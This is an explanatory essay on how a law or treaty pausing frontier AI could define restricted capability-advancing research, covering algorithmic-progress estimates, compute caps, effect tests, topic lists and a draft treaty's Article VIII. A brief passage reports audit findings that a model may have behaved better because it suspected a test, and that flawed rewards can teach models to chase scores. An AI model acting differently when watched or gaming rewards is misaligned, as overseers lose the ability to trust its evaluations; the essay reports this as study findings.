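# Defining which machine learning research counts as capability-advancing

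## What algorithmic research does and why a rule would need to define it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire abilities from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Research in the field is "capability-advancing" if it makes AI systems more capable or lets them reach the same capability with less computing power. The label matters because of proposals to halt or slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Such proposals often limit computing power, and several would also limit research. A limit on research needs a definition precise enough that a researcher and an inspector would agree on whether it covers a given project.

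### How a model is made and improved

Current AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automated training process sets the weights by repeatedly changing them in small steps to improve the model's outputs.

That process uses data, compute and algorithms. Data is the text, code, images or other material the network learns from. Compute is the computation used to train, test or run a system. Engineers usually count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. They describe a training run by its total, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes a trillion trillion operations. Algorithms are the methods, such as the layout of the network, the procedure that adjusts its weights, and the plan for how large a network to train on how much data.

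Training has two main stages. In the first, general stage, called pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. It guesses what comes next in a passage, and the training process adjusts its weights according to how far off the guess was. Researchers score the result by pre-training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats this prediction step as the source of a model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it.

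Post-training is the training after pre-training that shapes a model's skills and behavior. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Post-training can add a great deal of capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal pre-training losses. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

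Inference is running a finished model. An inference-time method improves the model's answers without changing its weights, for instance by letting it reason at length before it replies. In practice, the stages are hard to separate. The research group Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures from about the time that developers scaled up inference compute, relied more on reinforcement learning and released models that reason at length. These changes came within the same few months, so nobody can attribute the speed-up to one of them with much confidence.

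### Putting a number on a better method

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that gives more capability from the same compute. It includes new network designs, such as the transformer used in today's language models, as well as better training procedures and cleaner data. To compare such different improvements, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) counts one algorithm as twice as good as another if it achieves the same result on a benchmark, a standard test, with half the compute.

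Turned around, that gives the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise, without a new method, to match what the method achieves. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through a case with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a year's worth of new methods. It then looks at how performance rose with compute under the 2025 methods and reads off how much compute those methods would have needed to match the new model. The answer is 10^26 FLOP. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives a gain of about 3. The company spent three times the compute and got the result of ten times the compute, and the new methods account for the difference. (The same method can give a different figure in a small run than in a large one.)

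Ho and Besiroglu's group fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that algorithmic progress had halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. This is a gain of slightly less than threefold a year, which later writers round to 3. The estimate is historical and covers only pre-training. Over the same period, growth in compute contributed even more to performance than algorithms did.

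A newer estimate takes in post-training too, since it starts from what finished models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in a simple way:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Models in a family that shares one recipe differ in compute, F, but not in b, so comparing them gives an estimate for k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is shaky because it rests on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, which are consistent with anything from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year, and because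 it assumes the same rate at every scale of compute. Tracking the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones raises the central estimate to about 9.

### What happens under a fixed cap

These rates are the main argument for restricting research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a little below what several near-frontier models of 2025 used. If governments adopted that cap but did not restrict research, methods would keep improving, and each year a run at the cap would match a larger run under the old methods. The table shows how many times larger.

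| Years under the cap | Gain of 3x a year | Gain of 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 |
| 4 | 81 | 1,296 |

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, then four years after the cap takes effect, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP will match what 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP could do on the day it began. At sixfold a year, the equivalent is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The draft treaty also exempts runs below 10^22 FLOP from any approval or monitoring. A run just under that threshold would match what a 10^24 FLOP run could do when the cap began in a little over four years at the slower rate, and in about two and a half at the faster one.

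Capability grows with the logarithm of compute, so a factor of 1,296 in compute does not make a model 1,296 times as capable. Four years of progress in methods alone would still add about 1.2 units on the 2025 capability scale. That is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a large gain under a cap meant to stop progress.

The exact numbers are unreliable because compounding magnifies any error in the yearly rate. The 95% confidence interval in the 2024 study, a halving every 5 to 14 months, gives four-year factors from about 11 to nearly 780. The arithmetic also assumes that research would continue at its old pace under a cap, although the cap would take away the large runs on which researchers try out new methods.

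But the pace may have picked up. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written with Tom Cunningham for the evaluation organization METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the bend in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

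That is not a sevenfold rise in algorithmic progress, since loss also falls when a company trains with more compute. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, so that two years of accumulated research and a series of larger runs reached its models together. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text. The backlog explanation seems quite plausible, but it still attributes part of the improvement to better methods, and it is a reason not to treat 3 or 6 as fixed.

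### Why some proposals restrict research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think a long halt requires it for three reasons. First, algorithms would keep improving each year, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computer clusters, until ordinary consumer machines became dangerous. Second, progress also comes in jumps that give little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Third, some approach other than today's neural networks might succeed with far less compute than any cap would catch.

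*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) independently supports the point about jumps. It attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the move from an older network design to the transformer. If that pattern holds, a definition that covered many small refinements but missed one new architecture would miss most of the progress.

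Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3x to 60x a year and concludes that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett adds that compute limits would probably stop working altogether once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes more narrowly that even a compute limit set below current practice will not pause development, because data quality and algorithms will keep improving. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, agrees that algorithmic progress weakens compute limits but is less hopeful about restricting research, because it is much harder to restrain than access to compute.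 Any compute that escapes control therefore becomes more powerful as methods improve.

A rule would still need to specify which research to restrict. Barnett would target research that raises general capabilities, without defining the exact scope. Scher and colleagues want the restriction to be as narrow as possible, with exemptions for applications such as self-driving cars.

### Four familiar words that do not draw the line

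People in the field already sort their work into general, applied, safety and efficiency research, but these four labels describe different aspects of a project. That is a problem for a drafter who wants to restrict some of the categories and exempt the rest.

"General" describes an aim, such as finding a network design that predicts any kind of text better, with no particular product in mind. "Applied" describes a use, such as a vision system for self-driving cars. "Safety" describes a benefit, such as the reduction in harm that researchers hope for when they train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. "Efficiency" describes an effect. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues published a better rule for dividing compute between network size and the amount of data, and Ho and colleagues calculated that it cut the compute needed at frontier scale by a factor of two to four.

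One project can fit all of these descriptions. Suppose a carmaker's researchers want their hazard-detection network to learn from less video, so that the company can afford to test it in more dangerous situations before selling it. They look for a training procedure that would work on any network, and find one that also halves the cost of training language models. The project has an applied use, a safety benefit, an effect on efficiency and a general aim. A law that restricted efficiency research and exempted applied research would both restrict and exempt the resulting paper. The safety label has the same weakness, because safety research can produce gains in general capability as a by-product, which are called capability externalities.

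### Judging a definition

Restricted research is research that a law or agreement either prohibits or allows only under monitoring. Four questions help in judging any definition of it.

1. Does it catch what matters? A rule that covered network designs and forgot data selection would let the factors in the table go on growing through better data.
2. Does it spare what does not matter? Much machine learning research has no bearing on frontier systems, and every needless restriction costs useful work and goodwill.
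3. Can researchers tell in advance where they stand? A penalty for a result that nobody foresaw comes too late, because other people can use a method once they know it. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.
4. Does it resist relabeling? Relabeling means describing research under an exempt heading although its content and effect are those of restricted research. The carmaker's team could do this without telling a single lie.

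Answering these questions involves trade-offs. Broader wording covers more of the research a rule is meant to restrict, but also more of the research it is meant to leave alone. If the boundary is simple enough for everyone to know in advance, people can also plan their work to stay just outside it.

A rule could draw the boundary in five main ways. An effect test covers research according to how much it raises capability. A topic list names the fields or methods the rule covers or exempts. A compute ceiling covers any experiment that uses more than a set amount of compute or hardware. An actor rule covers research according to who does it, whatever its content. Under case-by-case review, a body sees the research and then decides whether to restrict it.

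## Defining restricted research by its measured effect on capability

An effect test sets a threshold, such as a doubling of efficiency, and restricts any research whose results exceed it. Supporters of a halt worry about capability that keeps rising while compute stays fixed, not about new network designs as such. An effect test is attractive because it measures that rise directly, whereas a list of topics or a limit on hardware measures something that only tends to accompany it.

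Under an effect test, it also doesn't matter how researchers label their work. The carmaker's training procedure halves the cost of training a language model, so it has a gain of 2 whether the team calls the project applied, safety or efficiency research. The test also covers methods that haven't been invented yet. A legislature that listed the important language-model methods in 2016 would have left out the transformer, which appeared the following year. An effect test would also replace the words "significantly" and "dramatically", on which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty depends, with a figure.

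Defining restricted research by its measured effect on capability is difficult because the same method can get different results depending on how large the test runs are, which older method the testers compare it with, and what they measure.

### A gain that changes with scale

Suppose an old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, and a new method reaches the same level with a smaller amount, C/f(C). The factor f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. If f(10^20) = 4, the new method needs only 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP to match the old method's performance at 10^20 FLOP. The gain is written as a function of C because it can vary with scale. It may be 4 at 10^20 FLOP and 40 at a larger scale.

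A little algebra shows when this happens. For many methods, the part of the loss that more training can still remove falls as a power of compute. Call it aC^(−α) for the old method and a′C^(−α′) for the new one. Setting the new method's loss at compute C/f(C) equal to the old method's loss at compute C gives:

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

If the two exponents are equal, C cancels out and the gain is the same in small and large runs. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls a method compute-independent if its gain is similar at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of the benefit appears only in large runs.

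In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for this difference, mainly by comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, while a transformer relates all the words of a passage to one another at once.

In one set of experiments, Gundlach's team took a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) or the way the network represents word order. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most single changes made less than a 2x difference, and the common schedules for shrinking the training steps over time hardly differed. Multiplied together, the single gains, including the switch from an LSTM, came to 21.7x, but the modern transformer was actually 7.9 times as efficient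 as the LSTM, presumably because the improvements overlap.

In another set of experiments, the team trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights, and fitted curves to the results. The 7.9x gain applies to a very small run, at the performance a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP. At a better level of performance, the gain was 29x. The curves imply a gain of about 77x at the compute levels of 2017 and 352x at those of 2023, even for an early transformer without the later refinements. The gain from those refinements stays roughly constant, because transformers with and without them improved at nearly the same rate as compute rose.

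Suppose a law restricted any method with a gain of 10x or more. A team that compared a small transformer with a small LSTM and measured a gain of 7.9x would be free to publish. A team that made the same comparison with somewhat larger networks and measured 29x would have done restricted research. The 7.9x includes refinements from after 2017, so the original transformer would have been even further below the threshold in the small comparison.

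Small tests can mislead even more than this. Sanderson and colleagues trained language models at two small scales and found that the compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. A regulator who ran that test would have recorded a gain below 1 and classed the methods as a step backward. Similarly, according to Gundlach's team, the 2022 rule for dividing compute between network size and data performs about as well as the earlier rule in the range of small runs used to fit the earlier rule, and better only on larger runs.

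Testers could reasonably measure a method at several small scales and extrapolate to a large one, as Gundlach's team did to get the figure of 352x, but extrapolation magnifies small errors. Suppose a new method has a fitted exponent of 0.10 and an old one has 0.08. By the formula above, the gain grows about 16-fold between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP. If the old method's exponent is really 0.075, the gain grows about 32-fold. An error of 0.005 in one exponent changes the result by a factor of two, which is enough to decide a borderline case. Gundlach's team warn that their own multipliers could be sensitive to the exponent they fitted for LSTMs.

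### Slicing a large gain into small ones

A threshold also gives people a reason to keep each gain below it. Suppose the law restricts gains of 2x or more, and a company finds five independent improvements of 1.5x each. Each improvement is lawful, but together they give a gain of 1.5^5, or about 7.6x.

That calculation assumes that the gains multiply cleanly, which they did not in the MIT experiments. The combined gain there was 7.9x instead of the predicted 21.7x, a loss of about a third on a logarithmic scale. If the five improvements overlapped to the same degree, they would give about 3.9x, which is still almost double the limit. This could happen without the company planning it. Most of the innovations that Gundlach's team examined contributed less than 1.5x each, so ordinary research in this field produces small steps.

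Counting gains cumulatively would fix this, but the rule would have to specify whose gains to add up. If five companies each publish one 1.5x improvement, a per-company count stays at 1.5x for each, while anyone who reads all five papers gets the combined benefit. A worldwide count would include the combined gain, but it would also make the fifth team's modest result unlawful because of what four other teams did, possibly in the same month and without the fifth team's knowledge.

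How much progress an effect test with a high threshold would cover depends on how that progress is distributed. In the MIT reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023, the total gain at 2023 compute levels is 3,360x. The transformer and the 2022 rule for balancing network size and data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, while the refinements whose gain does not grow with scale total 2.6x. A test with a fairly high threshold, applied at large scale, could have exempted all of those refinements and still covered most of the progress.

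This is perhaps the best empirical argument for the effect test, but the reconstruction is a factor of 6.5 short of the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues estimated for the same years. Gundlach's team suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into units, or a long tail of small innovations could account for the difference. If small innovations account for all of it, they multiplied efficiency by about 17 over the period, rather than by 2.6.

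### Compared with what, and measured on what

Every gain is relative to some older method, and the choice of that method can decide the result even when the measurements are all correct. Gundlach's team illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the network's many parts. The gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at 2x when measured against ordinary transformers.

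A law could fix the baseline permanently, say at the best published method on the day it takes effect. The whole field would then share one permitted gain, and once researchers had used it up, any further improvement, however small, would exceed the limit. The law could instead update the baseline each year to whatever method is then standard. A field that improves by 1.9x a year would then never exceed a 2x limit, yet would gain 13x in four years. The fixed baseline seems better suited to a halt, since a moving one only limits the speed of progress.

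Competent researchers can get different answers even when they agree on a baseline. For the mixture-of-experts design, Gundlach's team uses a figure of 2x from the literature. Sanderson and colleagues settle on about 7x, based on an experiment that held the compute per piece of text constant. They also compare DeepSeek-V3, which uses the design, with Meta's LLaMA 3.1-405B, which does not. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and 30.8 million for the Meta model, which suggests 11x, but they caution that the companies used different chips and that DeepSeek's model included other improvements. A 5x rule would permit the design under the 2x estimate and restrict it under the other two.

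The choice of metric matters at least as much. Loss is convenient, but it depends on the test text, so it is a poor way to compare training data. Gundlach's team ran no experiments on data for this reason. Loss also doesn't capture other kinds of improvement. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful without making its pre-training more efficient, and software that runs the same arithmetic faster doesn't change the FLOP count.

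### The dispute over loss as a limit

In late 2026 the chief scientists of the two leading AI companies argued in public about whether loss measures capability well enough to be the basis for a limit. They were discussing limits on models, not research, but the data they released are the best evidence yet on what measure an effect test could use.

Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by pre-training loss, also called log-perplexity, and use it to inform shared safety standards. The central idea is "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a specific milestone.

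机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the exchange, lists Pachocki's reasons for choosing loss, and they are good ones. Loss sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and does not saturate as ordinary benchmarks do. It can serve as a warning of abilities that no test has yet detected, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

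OpenAI's figures give some idea of where limits might fall. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Pachocki acknowledged weaknesses in the proposal, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories and the omission of progress outside pre-training. Larsen and colleagues think the comparison problem is manageable, because a third party could build one shared set of test text. The omission is harder to address, and Anthropic's reply is based on it.

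Kaplan welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds, as the jump from GPT-4o to o3 showed. The table shows that jump alongside the figures 机器之心 reports for other models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

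| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so losses are comparable only within a company. At OpenAI, a cap at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. At Anthropic, three successive models had nearly the same loss while the score rose by more than 10 points. Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. That fits the bottom of the table, where a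 much lower loss comes with a much higher score.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much capability progress loss fails to measure. Ivanov fitted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to the loss of the underlying pre-trained model and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The most capable open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress (the 95% interval is 35% to 75%) would have continued under a cap on loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models. The estimate may well understate the problem, since companies under a cap would put more effort into improvements that the cap didn't restrict.

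Losses can also fall sharply without a matching acceleration in the capability index. 机器之心 reports that METR saw this when it analyzed OpenAI's losses during 2026.

Kaplan's next drawback is that developers could easily make loss look worse without necessarily weakening the finished product, and customers do not pay for a low loss. Developers might change how the training steps shrink near the end of a run, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text become less like what the model has seen. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has an infinite perplexity on any text containing one but could still be extremely capable. They expect competent auditors to notice anything so crude. They are less sure about a company that trains its model to predict several words at once, which might be an attempt to evade the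 limit or simply a better method.

The remaining drawback is that Kaplan expects companies to respond to a cap with smaller pre-trained models and much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic considers this riskier because a flaw in how one task assigns rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models found slightly less misaligned behavior in those with stronger pre-training, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this finding preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to suspect a test, so it may have behaved better only because it thought it was being tested.

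Kaplan's alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures for unreleased models. Companies would also wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for capability research.

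### What carries over from models to research

Pachocki and Kaplan both propose limits on models or on what companies do with them, but neither proposal restricts the discovery of methods. Under a rule that a model's loss may not fall below 0.76, a company could still lawfully invent and keep a procedure that would lower its next model's loss to 0.70.

Larsen and colleagues consider this one of the main weaknesses of the idea. Companies would still have a reason to improve their algorithms, and the unused improvements would pile up. Someone could leak or steal them. If the companies later relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, progress could jump most of the way back to the old trend. Larsen and colleagues support a cap on loss anyway, but they would prefer one that also limits progress in pre-training algorithms. Such a cap would again involve restricting research, which raises the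 question of which lessons from the dispute still apply.

If regulators measured a method's gain by loss at a given compute, they would miss improvements made in post-training. The reinforcement learning that took OpenAI from GPT-4o to o3, for example, would have a gain of about 1, since the loss barely changed. A research rule would therefore have to use a score taken after post-training. But that score depends on how good the post-training is, so the measured gain of a new pre-training method would vary with the quality of the post-training later applied to it.

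A method's measured effect on capability is easier to game than a model's capability score. Kaplan defends capability scores by arguing that a company can make its model look weak only by selling a weak product or by lying, and that lies are easier for auditors to catch. But a method still being tested has no customers, so a team loses no sales by making it look weak. The team can spend months tuning the old method and an afternoon tuning the new one, then report both results truthfully. Tuning can change results a lot. Gundlach's team point out that researchers long thought a simple optimizer called SGD was inherently worse than the standard one, Adam, for training transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap by finding the right settings. They accept that better settings for LSTMs might shrink the gains they measured.

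A company training a larger model with a familiar recipe can predict its loss from smaller runs and stop short of the cap, but researchers testing a new method have no earlier runs to warn them that they are about to exceed it.

### Measuring the effect requires doing the research

Researchers can measure f(C) only after doing the research that the law is meant to restrict. They have to build the new method, get it working, and train both it and the old method at compute C. For a method like the transformer, C has to be large because a test at small C gives the wrong answer.

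Gundlach's team describe the same difficulty for researchers. Scale-dependent methods can look modest in small runs, and some may hurt small models and help only large ones, so researchers may have to use a lot of compute before they can recognize an important method. Limits on compute would therefore slow the discovery of such methods as well as their use. That is some comfort to supporters of a halt, but regulators would also need large runs to measure a method's effect.

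A cap on training runs would at least limit the testing required, because a lawful developer could never use a method at a scale above the cap. Under the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, testers would need to know a method's effect only up to that scale. But a regulator that tested every promising idea at 10^24 FLOP would be doing near-frontier training itself, and it would end up with a collection of the world's best methods that someone would have to keep secret.

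Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, decided against measuring effects. They want to limit the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities, but they say no workable definition can track whether an activity will actually improve them. Instead, they look for categories that experts can apply consistently even when those experts disagree about how useful a project is. Westover and Sheffield would rather cover too much than too little.

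A law could still give measured gains a smaller role by requiring a team to stop and report as soon as any comparison showed a gain of more than 2x. This would hold back the larger runs and the publication that normally follow. But the team would already have the method, and it could not have known at the start that it would have to stop.

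## Listing forbidden topics and exempting applied work

With a topic list, researchers can find out whether a project is forbidden before they begin it. The list names fields or methods, such as AI chip design, so anyone can check a project's description against it without first building the method and measuring its gain.

The best argument for a list is that ordinary institutions can use it. A judge can decide from a paper and its code whether a team worked on chip design, with experts explaining the terms. Under an effect test, the judge would need the results of a large training run. Universities can check grant applications against a list, and journals can check manuscripts. In the notes to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions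 on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once such work became illegal. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement, but it must also depend on people knowing which work is illegal.

A list can also be narrow. If a law names three methods, researchers working on anything else in machine learning can continue without paperwork or inspections. The U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent for restricting knowledge by subject. It restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material for power. Unlike "general-purpose AI", however, fissionable material is a physical substance with known properties.

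### What Article VIII covers

Scher and colleagues put their list in Article VIII of the draft treaty. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Paragraph 1 restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make it harder to verify that countries are complying. It then gives four clauses. Paragraphs 1 and 2 both exempt applied work. The table separates the topic in each provision from its condition.

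| Provision | Topic | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Methods for training general-purpose AI | Would "significantly" raise capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed |
| 1(b), first part | Distributed or decentralized training | Would enable ASI development outside monitored facilities |
| 1(b), second part | Training methods | "Specifically optimized" to evade the treaty's compute limits |
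| 1(c) | Fabrication of AI-relevant chips or their components | Any advancement |
| 1(d) | Design of AI chips | Any gain in performance or efficiency |
| 1 and 2, exemption | Specific applications | Does not advance general cognitive capabilities |

Clause (a) matters most for algorithmic progress, and it is an effect test without a numerical threshold. A researcher can easily tell whether a project involves training general-purpose systems, but that doesn't settle whether the treaty restricts it. Suppose a new procedure halves the cost of training. One official might call that dramatic, while another might compare it with the transformer's estimated factor of 7.2 and call it routine. The clause has the same problems of scale and baseline as the effect test, and it lacks the threshold that would at least define what the officials disagree about.

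Clause (b) deals with training methods that split one run among many sites. Scher and colleagues include it because inspectors would struggle to find a run spread over small clusters. Suppose several hospitals develop a way to train a shared diagnostic model without pooling their patients' records. Their work is clearly distributed training, but the clause restricts it only if the method would also enable ASI development outside monitored facilities. That condition may well exempt the hospitals, but it requires them to predict what other people could do with their method. The second part of the clause depends on purpose, so if two teams wrote identical code, one to evade the limits and the other to save money, only the first would break the rule.

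The two chip clauses come closest to a plain list of topics. Scher and colleagues want to stop improvements in chip design because a data center with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. They want to stop improvements in fabrication because inspectors can monitor chip production only while it remains complex and concentrated in a few places. The term "AI chips" is hard to define, however, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their rules on chip clusters avoid this problem by counting total computing capacity, but a clause about research on "AI chips" can't do that. The opening words of paragraph 1 also apply to both clauses, so a chip designer's lawyer could argue that a 1% saving in electricity doesn't materially advance anything toward ASI.

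Paragraph 1 exempts applied work in medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. Paragraph 2 permits and encourages applied research, and adds fields such as climate modeling, materials science and robotics for specific tasks. Both paragraphs exempt work only if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities, but paragraph 1 adds the words "toward ASI levels". A project that slightly improved general reasoning in a model far below superintelligence might therefore be exempt under paragraph 1 but not under paragraph 2.

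This condition makes the exemption nearly redundant for training methods, because work that doesn't advance general capabilities already falls outside clause (a). An unconditional exemption for medical research would be much easier to read, but people could also abuse it much more easily.

### The notes and an earlier draft

The notes to Article VIII describe a much wider ban than the article does. In the notes, Scher and colleagues write that governments would have to ban any work that "might make AIs more efficient to train" or more capable, including methods for pre-training, post-training and inference. Clause (a) mentions only training methods, and only large improvements. "Might" is also a weaker standard than the article's "would", since almost any new idea might help.

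The difference matters because steady yearly progress is one of the drafters' reasons for restricting research. Most of the innovations the MIT team examined contributed less than 1.5x each, which few people would call dramatic. As worded, the article could restrict an advance as large as the transformer but leave much of the steady progress unrestricted, while a ban that followed the notes would restrict both.

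An earlier version was closer to the notes. *Article VIII*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts any improvement to "methods used to create frontier models" that would raise capability or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It doesn't use the qualifiers "significantly" or "dramatically", and it doesn't exempt applied work. The full text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, defines those methods with a list that includes network designs, optimizers, ways of splitting text into units, the selection and generation of data, and training algorithms. The list doesn't include prompting or other methods that leave the weights unchanged.

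That definition is much closer to a real topic list. The November 2025 draft still contains it, but Article VIII no longer uses the phrase it defines. Putting the phrase back would give researchers something concrete to check their work against. It would also cover a great many minor improvements, which is presumably why the drafters narrowed the clause.

Neither version of Article VIII exempts safety research. The closest provision, in the article on training, lets the treaty's technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP, but these exceptions cover training runs, not research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the draft describes them as specialized runs for "narrow safety or medical purposes". The earlier version also invites countries to fund research on alignment, which aims to make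 AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but does not exempt it. A safety team would have to show, like everyone else, that its work did not materially advance AI toward superintelligence.

### Approving methods instead of forbidding them

A law can instead list the methods it permits. Scher and colleagues propose this for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, which could use only techniques on an "AI Technique Whitelist". Before a run begins, the developer would have to submit all of its code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would then check the code against the whitelist at the training facility, and either country could refuse approval.

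A whitelist shifts the burden of proof from the official to the developer. If a law forbids certain topics, an official who wants to stop a project must show that it falls under one of them, so a method the drafters never imagined is lawful. Under a whitelist, that method is unlawful until someone adds it, because the developer must show that every technique is already approved. The earlier version of the treaty was less strict. Its article on training had no whitelist, and a developer could proceed with a run if the international agency didn't respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend that period.

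The Atomic Energy Act set a similar default. It restricted data on the subjects it named from the moment anyone produced it, and kept it restricted unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would do no harm. This is called the "born secret" doctrine.

The whitelist would delay harmless new methods. Suppose a hospital wants to use 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model that reads scans, with a training procedure that works only on images. It could probably start at once under a list of forbidden topics, but under the whitelist it would have to wait for the procedure to be approved or get an exception. The draft gives no criteria for adding techniques to the whitelist, so the technical body would still have to decide which ones advance general capability.

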